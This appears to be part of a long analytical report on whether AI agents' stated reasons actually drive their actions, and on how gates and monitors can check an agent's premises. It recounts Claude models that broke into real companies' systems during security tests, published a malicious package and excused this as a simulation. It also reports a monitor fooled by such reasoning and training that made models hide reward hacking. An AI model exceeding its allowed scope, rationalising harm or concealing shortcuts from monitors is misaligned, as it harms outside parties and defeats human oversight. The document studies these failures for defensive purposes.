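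## Whether the stated premise is what moved the agent

In its log, the cost-cutting agent justifies the shutdown by saying that two weeks without significant activity show the server is unused. This is a stated premise, one the agent gives to explain its action. An operative premise is one that influences the action, so the agent would act differently if its belief in the premise changed. A stated premise may also be operative, but the log would look the same if an agent with orders to save money stopped every server it could and added a plausible sentence about usage each time.

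To find out which kind of agent she has, an engineer can change the evidence and see whether the action changes. She goes back to the moment before the shutdown, replaces the quiet usage figures with busy ones, and lets the model continue. Its behaviour varies from run to run, so she repeats this many times and compares the rates:

effect = P(action | evidence for the premise) − P(action | evidence against it)

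Suppose the agent stops the server in 90 of 100 runs when the usage figures show it is quiet. If it does so in only 5 of 100 when they show it is busy, the effect is 85 percentage points and the agent is acting on the premise. If it does so in 88, the agent's statement about usage explains almost nothing. A small effect can also mean that the agent overlooked the new figures or didn't believe them, so the engineer also needs evidence that its belief changed. Usually the only evidence is what the agent writes and how it answers questions.

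Zhang and colleagues' test concerns the correct decision, so by that test "nothing needs this server" is a premise of the shutdown even if the agent ignores it.

Suppose a gate verifies whatever reason the agent gives. The agent writes that the server has been quiet for 14 days, the gate confirms it, and the shutdown goes ahead. If the agent would have stopped the server anyway, the gate has checked a reason that didn't affect the agent's behaviour. Any other true statement would have worked as well, and if the gate rejects one reason, the agent can offer another. A gate with a fixed list of conditions for each type of action avoids this because the agent doesn't choose what the gate checks. But for anything missing from the list, the company still depends on the agent's judgement, so it matters whether the agent would act differently if the facts were different.

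### Four attacks during security tests

The best-documented case of this problem involves Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A fourth incident came to light in August. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a machine belonging to a fictional company. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt said which systems were off limits.

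- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
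- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It later entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

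In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems mainly because they falsely believed those systems were part of the exercise. The prompt had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. But it noted that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising a real system, and that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, whatever it believed.

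In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had written. After a longer investigation, it attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and to recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing their task even when this could do harm.

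### Rerunning the decisions with different evidence

Much of the new evidence comes from resampling, which works like the engineer's test. Researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen action, edited what the model had just seen or written, and had the model continue from that point many times. Another model then judged whether it took the action in each run.

| Model | Premise it stated | What the researchers added | Went ahead before → after |
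|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details | About 45% → about 45% |
| Research model | The system belongs to the exercise | A thought, in the model's own reasoning, that the company is real | 94.5% → 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | A domain record showing a business several years old | About 69% → about 67% |
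| Opus 4.7 | The same | A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | About 69% → about 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | The same | A note from the operator prohibiting access | About 69% → 0% |

The rates are comparable only within each model, because "went ahead" covers different actions over different numbers of steps.

The Mythos 5 row comes from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The added signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. This makes its claim that it was in a simulation look like an excuse.

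That conclusion is a little too strong. When the researchers asked the model after such reruns whether it might affect real people or systems, 17% of its answers acknowledged the possibility, compared with 10% without the added signs, and the margins of error overlapped. The model may have noticed the signs and still believed the internet was fake. If its belief barely changed, the reruns can't show much about whether that belief influenced its actions.

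The researchers then made a blunter edit, adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After that, no run published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated place to publish it. So the question of what was real did affect Mythos 5 once the evidence was explicit. The model seems to have acted on a weaker premise than the stated one, roughly that the internet was not *certainly* real, which almost any evidence leaves possible.

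Reminding the model of its limits also helped, but the effect faded. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when it had just read a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns had followed the message. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, where the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

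### Reading the same outputs out of context

Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the acting model clearly made that judgment for three of its actions (1%). It described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

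The gap probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had a direct question to answer, while the acting model was busy with a task. The acting model had also read a prompt saying there was no internet access, which was a fair reason to be sceptical at first but a much weaker one after more than a thousand actions on what kept looking like the real internet.

The order of events is harder to explain away. Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package long before it was most confident that nothing was real, the belief that was supposed to justify the decision. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400.

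The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of those that the researchers described as private notes. When it conceded a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plans in 7%.

Evidence from inside the model is weaker. One of Anthropic's tools translates the numerical activity behind a model's words into short English descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool found that words of doubt, such as "perhaps", were active slightly more often when the model called its surroundings simulated (at 11.6% of positions in the text, against 8.2% in a comparison set).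 But the first tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and the second measures only single words. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise a passage in which the model argues for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive and puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence.

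### Opus 4.7 and permission

Permission was the premise that mattered for Opus 4.7. It had already accepted that the company was real, so the domain record made almost no difference. The notice and the operator's note changed its behaviour a great deal, and most of the contact that remained after the notice was read-only. However, a prohibition is an instruction as well as evidence, so part of the effect may be simple obedience, which doesn't require the model to have thought about permission beforehand.

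Opus 4.7's reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, so the model apparently hadn't thought about it much. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it admitted every time that it had no permission. A gate that required the name of the person who gave permission would have exposed the lack of permission before the attack.

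The research model's belief also mattered, but it came from a biased reading of the evidence. The model read 31% of the evidence it examined as signs of a real internet, while a separate copy read 66% of the same evidence that way. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model had stopped by itself. But in the reruns it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so stopping when it did may have been luck. When the instructions offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of losing its target. It seems to have been looking for a way to finish the task rather than for something to attack.

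Anthropic has not yet run these experiments on the Opus 4.6 incident. The model's reasoning described its targets as part of the exercise 87% of the time and never as simulated. Without reruns, nobody can tell whether that description affected its actions.

### When the stated premise is true

To see how often models behave this way, Anthropic built simulated versions of the tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates may overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

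In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. A gate that checked the stated premise would have confirmed it, but the company would not have learned what the model would do on a real network. The newer models reached this conclusion less often, and were less likely to do serious harm when they did. The improvement therefore seems to come partly from a change in what the models are willing to do, and not only from a change in what they believe.

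Training may explain why models adopt this premise so readily, since many training environments really are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application wasn't real. The website or application was in fact not real each time. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it compared the released model with a version that had more training on tasks designed to teach limits, such as accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle prevents success. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

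### A monitor that accepted the excuse

Anthropic uses a language model as a monitor to review agents' records after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 record, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only user messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

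Despite this result, the other incidents are a reason to keep showing monitors the reasoning. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It also flagged the research model's incident, but only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. From the tool calls and results alone, it flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. On Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents but raised more false alarms.

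The judge in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions before they run, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. This fits the earlier experiments. An agent learns from a denial that it lacks permission, but this changes what it does only if its behaviour depends on having permission.

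### Training pressure on written reasoning

A developer who dislikes what a model writes in its reasoning could train the model to stop writing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training on written reasoning. Google analysed an existing training run in which the model sometimes took shortcuts to a good score, which is called reward hacking.

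During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google's run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the first run. OpenAI had published a similar warning earlier. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that work, models under enough training pressure learn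 to hide their intent in what they write.

Suppose a company logs its agents' reasons and rewards the cost-cutting agent for explanations that reviewers approve of. The logs would improve whether the agent learned to examine servers more carefully or just learned which explanations reviewers like.

### How faithfully models report their reasons

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reveals what influenced the model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test for whether a monitor can learn what it needs from the reasoning. One kind relies on intervention, as Anthropic's reruns do. For example, researchers might add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning reveals the hint's influence. According to the study, monitoring written reasoning has so far been effective at detecting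 misbehaviour, but it may be fragile as training methods and models change.

The most encouraging results come from tasks that a model can't do without writing out its working. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which a model had to solve a hard science problem while making its reasoning look like it was about a different science. Two Gemini models could not fool the monitor without help. Written reasoning was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, credit their team at Google DeepMind with moving the field away from the view that such reasoning is often unfaithful.

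This is less reassuring for a decision that takes hardly any working out, such as stopping a server. Models can also do a growing range of things without writing anything down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in AISI's tests to solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

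AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they omit their real reasons in ordinary use, which is what a company reading its agents' logs would most want to know.

Few researchers conclude that the reasoning is worthless. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour, but they recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods. The risk is greatest when no other methods are available. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (September 2026), Brodsky reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something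 has gone wrong.

### Checking the fact as well as reading the reason

The decisive fact in Anthropic's tests was whether an address belonged to the exercise, and people could check that without understanding the models. A gate on the test network with a list of the exercise's addresses could have blocked the attacks whether a model was mistaken, biased or indifferent. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

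Anthropic and its testing partner also relied on a false premise, that the test machines had no internet access, and the prompts presented it to the models as fact. The models' later reasoning was biased, but the first false statement in each record came from the people running the test. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before the tests as one measure that could have prevented the attacks.

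The stated reasons were still useful to investigators. Opus 4.7's claim that a real company was part of the exercise raised the question of who had arranged for it to be included. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell whether it is working as intended.

When the cost-cutting agent proposes shutting down a server, the gate should look up what depends on that server, whatever reason the agent gives. It can then check any further facts stated in the reason. If the agent writes that this is only a test server, the gate should check the inventory before treating the shutdown as low-risk. If the inventory lists the server as production, the gate should block the shutdown, and an engineer can search the log for other servers the agent shut down for the same stated reason.

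## Which premises can be verified, and at what cost

Some premises are easy to check, such as what depends on a server, which takes one database query to look up. Critics can still argue that checking premises can't work as a general defence, because no program can settle such questions, nobody can list all the conditions an action needs, every check relies on something unchecked, and what a user wants isn't a fact anyone can look up.

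### A proof about every possible agent

Shi, Du and colleagues, who proposed the ratio of trust to risk, also offer a proof that predefined permissions fail. They call an agent safe if no input could lead it to violate its permission set, and their theorem is that no program can determine, for every agent, whether it is safe.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument then goes as follows:

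1. Suppose there is a perfect verifier V that labels any agent "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Take any program M and any input w.
3. Build an agent that ignores all outside instructions, simulates M on w, and carries out a forbidden action, `DELETE_ROOT`, if and only if M halts.
4. Give this agent to V. If V labels it unsafe, M halts. If V labels it safe, M never halts.
5. V would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so V cannot exist.

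The proof works for idealised agents with unlimited time and memory, but it concerns predicting what an agent will do, and a gate can block an action without predicting it. Suppose the company puts this same agent behind a gate that blocks `DELETE_ROOT`. If M halts, even after a billion steps, the agent requests the deletion and the gate blocks it; otherwise, the agent never makes the request.

An ordinary permission check could do this much, so the theorem doesn't show that static permissions fail. It shows that no program can certify every possible agent in advance so that the agents can then run without a gate.

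Checking a premise is a much smaller problem. For the server, the gate checks whether the list of dependent systems is empty and whether the last connection was more than 45 days ago. Each check takes one lookup and one comparison, both of which finish. The gate runs these checks for one server at one time, whatever program the agent is running.

Shi, Du and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that judging each action in its context doesn't help, because a harmless command that lists files may prepare for one that deletes them all, and predicting the whole sequence runs into the halting problem again. In that example, though, the gate can still check the deletion when the agent proposes it. The argument is stronger when every step looks acceptable, as in the three deployments that together leaked a customer database.

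They also use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. So no filter can determine, for every possible text, whether reading it would divert an agent from its task. This is a good reason to prefer checks that don't depend on the answer. A gate that looks up a payee in the company's records gets the same result even if an email has diverted the agent.

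### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it before a violation. He found that such a policy must meet three requirements:

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- It doesn't excuse a violation because of something that might happen later.
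- Any run that violates it does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and they take the form "this bad thing never happens". For example, a ban on sending messages after reading a certain file is a safety property. A guarantee that a seller will eventually serve every customer who pays is not, because at any point the seller might still deliver later. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. Policies on information flow fail the first requirement, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret were different. For a similar reason, according to *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), guardrails can't enforce some restrictions on the purpose of an agent's actions.

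"Never stop a server that has a listed dependent" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it because it receives the request before the server stops. "Never cause a payment to fail" is harder to enforce. The failure is a definite event, but if it happens at the end of the month, the gate can no longer prevent it. Schneider describes a similar difficulty with a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds, since a monitor can't stop time from passing.

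The company therefore has to enforce a substitute that it can evaluate when the agent proposes the shutdown, such as the 45-day rule. Schneider warns that a stricter policy can also forbid harmless runs, and the strictest forbids all runs. The 45-day rule forbids harmless runs when it blocks the shutdown of servers that nobody will use again. It also allows the shutdown of a server that one system contacts once a year.

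The preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. It proves that a gate given correct answers to a fixed list of true-or-false questions can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations its rules can recognise from the answers and the history of actions. These include a daily limit on payments to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers has the same form, but the answer to "does this email contain personal data?" comes from a judge that makes mistakes. The main difficulty in checking premises is therefore getting correct answers.

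Undecidability does return when the people who write the rules want software to tell them whether a set of rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rule language includes two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero. If the counters can only go up, a program can always answer for a narrower language, using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules. That language still covers spending limits, quotas and revocation, so most companies would lose little by using it.

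Even an enforceable rule may not make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds runtime monitoring the most practical approach but notes that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In customer service tests that the survey cites, models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and looked for other unsafe routes when they were blocked.

### Conditions that nobody listed

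The qualification problem is more serious, because it concerns which conditions the gate should check. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrates it with a rowboat. Crossing a river in one requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. McCarthy writes that "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements", however many such conditions a rule includes.

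In his section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy imagines giving someone the old puzzle about ferrying six people across a river in a boat for two. The person objects that the boat might leak, and when you rule that out, he suggests that a sea monster might swallow it. He could keep raising objections like these no matter how many you ruled out. McCarthy thinks assigning probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of the sea monster.

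McCarthy's solution is to assume that an action will work unless something prevents it, and then that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. He calls this second step circumscription. For moving one block onto another, the known obstacles might be that one of the objects isn't a block, something is already on top of one of them, or the block is too heavy. If none of these follows from the facts, the program concludes that the move will work.

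A new fact can overturn this conclusion, which can't happen in ordinary logic. If the company knows only that a server has no listed dependents and no recent connections, it may conclude that stopping the server will do no harm. It must withdraw that conclusion when someone points out that the payment system depends on the server. McCarthy accepts this, and writes that circumscription is a rule of inference in puzzles but "in life it is a rule of conjecture".

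Approval from a gate with a partial list of conditions is the same kind of conjecture. One failed condition justifies blocking the action, provided the condition is correct and necessary. But if every listed condition passes, the action may still fail one that isn't on the list. The log should therefore record which conditions the gate tested, not just label the action safe.

A partial list can still prevent most of the harm from the hazards it covers. In their replays of proposed operations, Zheng and colleagues also removed one condition at a time from the gate's list:

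| Conditions the gate tested | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|
| None | 39.3% |
| All except whether policy allows the operation | 8.0% |
| All except whether the resource is in the required state | 6.4% |
| All except whether someone has already done it | 4.0% |
| All except whether the data is intact | 0.0% |
| All four | 0.0% |

Each time a condition was left out, roughly the hazards it covered got through, while the other conditions kept working. The exact percentages depend on the mix of hazards the researchers chose.

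The condition on intact data was a backup, though it looks useless in this table because the check for repeated operations happened to catch the same faults. When Zheng and colleagues removed both, partly completed operations got through. A company that tested its conditions only one at a time might delete the backup to save effort. Badly written conditions were about as harmful as missing ones. For example, a gate that read the state of the wrong resource missed outdated readings and policy changes.

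### Where checking stops

A gate that consults the dependency database relies on the database being complete. Its completeness depends on engineers recording new connections, and someone could ask how the company knows they do. The regress argument generalises this:

1. A check supports a premise only if certain other premises are true, for example that its source is accurate.
2. Those premises need checks of their own.
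3. Those checks rely on still more premises, and so on without end.
4. So nobody ever verifies anything.

The first three steps are right, but the fourth follows only if a check is worthless until everything it relies on has also been checked. Suppose the agent is wrong about 2% of servers, and the database misses one in ten of those mistakes. Checking the database then reduces undetected mistakes from 2% of servers to 0.2%, even though nobody has proved that the database is complete. The check helps because it is usually right when the agent is wrong.

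In practice, engineers stop verifying at a trusted computing base, the components they assume work correctly. Schneider assumes that a monitor observes every relevant step, can stop the program it watches, and is protected from that program. *guardscope* (2026) explains how the first assumption can fail for agents. A gateway between the harness and its tool servers records requests in detail, but it can miss tools that the harness starts on its own machine and network connections opened directly by code that the agent runs. Monitoring inside the operating system catches nearly every action but doesn't record the content.

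Published guarantees also have limits. Zhang and colleagues call the proof about their evidence gate "intentionally modest" because it doesn't establish that the parsers behind the certificates are robust.

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) takes the checking one level further down, where it assumes an explicit limit on how many groups of sources can be faulty. Its gate starts with a list of possible states of the world and allows an action only if it would be safe in every state still on the list. The gate removes a state only when evidence against it comes from more separate groups than that limit. If at most one group can be faulty, the gate needs evidence from two, at least one of which must be sound, so faulty evidence alone can't remove the true state.

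If some evidence never arrives, a state it could have ruled out stays on the list, and the gate is more cautious than necessary. This is a sensible way for a check to fail, but the proof still depends on the limit and on a list written by trusted people. Evidence can't add a state they didn't think to include, such as "a payment system connects at the end of the month".

A check can reasonably stop at a premise that many decisions share, because the company can test that premise separately and less often, for example by comparing the dependency database with a full month of network traffic every quarter. Stopping is less reasonable when one quick test could settle the premise. For example, before the security tests in which Claude models attacked real companies, nobody had confirmed that the test machines were cut off from the internet.

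### What the user wants

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, a position paper, distinguish between whether an action would follow the rules and whether it would do what the user wanted. Some systems estimate the second with a score and allow the action if the score is high enough. Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can properly set that threshold:

1. Calibrating a score means comparing it with outcomes. Of 100 actions that score 0.9, about 90 should turn out to be what the user wanted.
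2. A spending rule has an outcome to compare with, because anyone can see afterwards whether the agent overspent.
3. Intent has no formal definition, and nobody can observe the user's state of mind, so nobody can count how many of the 100 actions matched it.
4. Ratings and corrections are poor substitutes, because they measure what users will put up with and depend on how things turned out.
5. So the score has no ground truth, and nobody can calibrate a threshold for it.

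Their argument doesn't use the undecidability theorem, so the reply about gates and finite checks doesn't answer it. They would keep the score but report it separately from the result on the rules, call it an estimate, and require a higher score for actions that are harder to undo.

A gate usually needs to check whether the user authorised this action, rather than the user's state of mind, and authorisation can leave a record. Under the standard of Zhao and colleagues, an agent must get the user's answer or disclose its doubt in time, and someone can check afterwards whether it did.

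Zhao and colleagues cite a legal precedent for this approach, a 1958 restatement of American agency law, which covers people who act for others. An agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction is ordinarily not authorised to act on it. The rule depends on what the agent should have noticed, which other people can judge without knowing what the principal was thinking.

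A user's assumptions also become easier to check when the user states them. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to act on records, for instance by deleting a folder, and in some runs the user added a claim such as "It is empty". They looked at 27 agents that usually acted when the claim was true. When the tool reported that the folder contained an item, the agents went ahead in 67% of runs without the claim and 28% of runs with it. When the folder was empty, adding the claim raised the share of runs in which they went ahead from 83% to 95%. The agents seem to have treated the claim as something to check against the record.

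Stating a false assumption can also make agents more likely to act on it. When a user asked to cancel a reservation and the search returned two, 18 agents went ahead in 65% of runs. When the user also said there was only one, they went ahead in 78%. Collecting users' assumptions would therefore be risky without a gate that looks them up.

Part of Bhatia and Neuman's argument still holds despite this reply. A user can approve an action without reading the question, be asleep when it arrives, or ask for something that won't solve the real problem. A company can use approval records to calibrate predictions of whether a user will approve an action, but not whether the user will be better off. Bhatia and Neuman also warn that constant requests for confirmation train people to approve everything, which would make even predictions of approval less useful.

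### Delay, engineering and false blocks

Software checks are usually fast. In the database tests by Zheng and colleagues, the median write took 0.19 milliseconds with a check of the required facts, about the same as the 0.22 milliseconds without one. Althoubi measured a median of 2.55 milliseconds for checking a typed command, though the first check of an unfamiliar program could take nearly three seconds because the software had to read the program's help text. Asking a colleague can take hours, so delay matters mainly for premises that only a person can settle.

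Writing the rules takes more effort. *Tether* (2026), whose benchmark policy has 24 rules plus numerous lists of allowed items and exemptions, describes writing such policies as tedious and error-prone. Checking a finished policy can be easier. An engineer states something that must never happen, such as secret data reaching the agent, and software tries to find a sequence of actions that would lead to it or prove that none exists.

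Each rule must also be matched to operations in the real system. Schneider points out that enforcing a ban on sending messages requires identifying every way to send one, and some are well hidden. This is one reason to give agents typed tools, which accept a named operation and its details, instead of letting them click through screens. Zhu and Cai note that preconditions are easier to check when a tool call names the operation. If an agent requests "stop server srv-204", the gate can look up that server, but if the agent clicks at a certain point on a page, the gate must first work out what the click would do.

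False blocks can be the biggest drawback of checking an agent's calls. Ray tested two small models as judges of an agent's calls, with 949 runs each. The stricter judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and left completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs.

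Adjusting the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. The available information sets a minimum rate of false blocks for each rate of missed violations, and only better information can lower that minimum. When Ray required 23 judges to miss no more than 5% of violations, the calibration procedure set every judge to block everything. The judges had only short instructions, so the result is a warning about judging from text but little evidence about a gate that can query a database.

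Even a correct block can cost the user money. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and then the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor rightly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the disclosure. Bhatia and Neuman would let the user make that choice before the monitor stops anything. Before paying, the agent could also have asked what documents the agency requires, so that the user could have withdrawn without losing a deposit.

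### How often premises are false

A check is more useful when the premises it tests are often false, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they are. *ACCORD* classified 30 failures on each of two benchmarks and found that the agent had acted before getting the information it needed in 8 failures on one and 11 on the other. The samples are small, and because they include only failures, they don't show how often actions go wrong.

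A company can estimate its own rate by running a gate in silent mode, where it records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. People then review those cases and a sample of the rest. Irreversible actions are too dangerous to let through unchecked, so they need a person's approval during the trial.

But silent mode can't show what an agent does after a block. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation, so the same gate would have different downsides in each. In reruns of 389 tasks with and without the stricter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the judge, but five only with it. A company should therefore follow silent mode with a limited trial in which the gate blocks actions.

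### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the company's agent proposes two kinds of action. It stops test servers, which anyone can restart within minutes, and it deletes old servers together with their only copy of the data. Both depend on the premise that nothing needs the server. All the numbers here are invented:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the premise is false | q | 2% |
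| Share of false premises that the check catches | c | 90% |
| Share of safe actions that it wrongly blocks | f | 5% |
| Cost of running the check once | k | $0.10 |
| Cost of each block, right or wrong, in staff time | B | $40 |
| Loss if a test server stops by mistake | L | $100 |
| Loss if the agent deletes a server by mistake | L | $20,000 |

Without a check, the expected loss per action is qL. With one, it is

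k + q(1 − c)L + [qc + (1 − q)f]B.

The total cost of the check is the cost of running it, plus the loss from mistakes it misses, plus the cost of its blocks. The check blocks 6.7% of actions, 1.8% correctly and 4.9% wrongly. At $40 per block, blocks cost an average of $2.68 per action.

| Action | Without the check | With the check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a test server | $2.00 | $0.10 + $0.20 + $2.68 = $2.98 | Costs $0.98 more |
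| Delete a server and its data | $400.00 | $0.10 + $40.00 + $2.68 = $42.78 | Saves $357.22 |

The same check is well worth its cost for the second action but not for the first. It breaks even when a mistake costs about $154. If building and maintaining it cost $30,000, the company would recover that after 84 deletions.

For test servers, fewer false blocks would make the check worthwhile. If it wrongly blocked only 1% of safe actions, it would reduce the expected loss from $2.00 to $1.41. The result also depends on how often the premise is false. If it were false for only one deletion in 10,000, the check would raise the expected loss from $2.00 to $2.30. The company might still want the check, because an average doesn't reflect how badly a single $20,000 loss could hurt a small firm.

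Some checks return a probability instead of a yes or no. With these numbers, the gate should block an action when the probability that its premise is false, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the $40 cost of a block. It should therefore block a deletion if that probability is above 0.2%, but block the shutdown of a test server only if it is above 40%. Ray's version of this rule also includes a term for how a block changes what the agent does next.

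The original shutdown is more like the deletions, because the company could restart the server but not undo the late payments. If the late payments cost the company $5,000, the expected loss would be $100.00 per shutdown without the check and $12.78 with it. Anyone who uses reversibility to decide what to check should therefore consider whether the company can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

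### How tractable each kind of premise is

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far, and they assume that the company controls the gate.

| Premise | Available check | Main failure | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command or edit is technically valid | Test the syntax; match the old text before replacing it | Blocks valid but unfamiliar options; allows valid commands that are unwise | High |
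| A record in the company's own database has a certain value | Condition inside the write | Nobody listed the condition that mattered | High |
| The agent is using the account or network it thinks it is | Test from outside the agent | The operators share the false belief and never run the test | High |
| The agent may act on this particular target | Approval or assignment that names the target | Nobody recorded the owner, or the approval is too broad | High if records exist, otherwise low |
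| A fact held by another system or organisation is true | Signed attestation, ideally from independent sources | The source is outdated, compromised or incomplete | Medium |
| A page or document shows what the agent reports | Certificates from several parsers | One trick fools several parsers, or the page lacks usable labels | Medium |
| A piece of information comes from a reliable source | Labels that record its origin | The origin is genuine but the writer was wrong | High for the origin, low for the writer's knowledge |
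| The user wants this action | A question, or disclosure while the action can be undone | The user approves without thinking | Medium for authorisation, low for what would serve the user best |
| Nothing will need the server in future | A long period without use, plus a question to the likely owners | A rare use that nobody remembers | Low |

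## Who should check an agent's premises

It matters who checks a premise, as well as whether anyone does. The payments team could have said at once that its system used the server every month, but nobody asked. The database, the cloud provider and the employee who wanted savings each had less information about how the server was used.

Four tests help to compare the candidates: access (whether the checker can find out the fact), independence (whether it would avoid the agent's mistake and resist the agent's influence), incentive (whether it gains from checking well) and liability (whether it bears the loss when it is wrong). The ratings below are judgements. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, which in the server case is the company itself.

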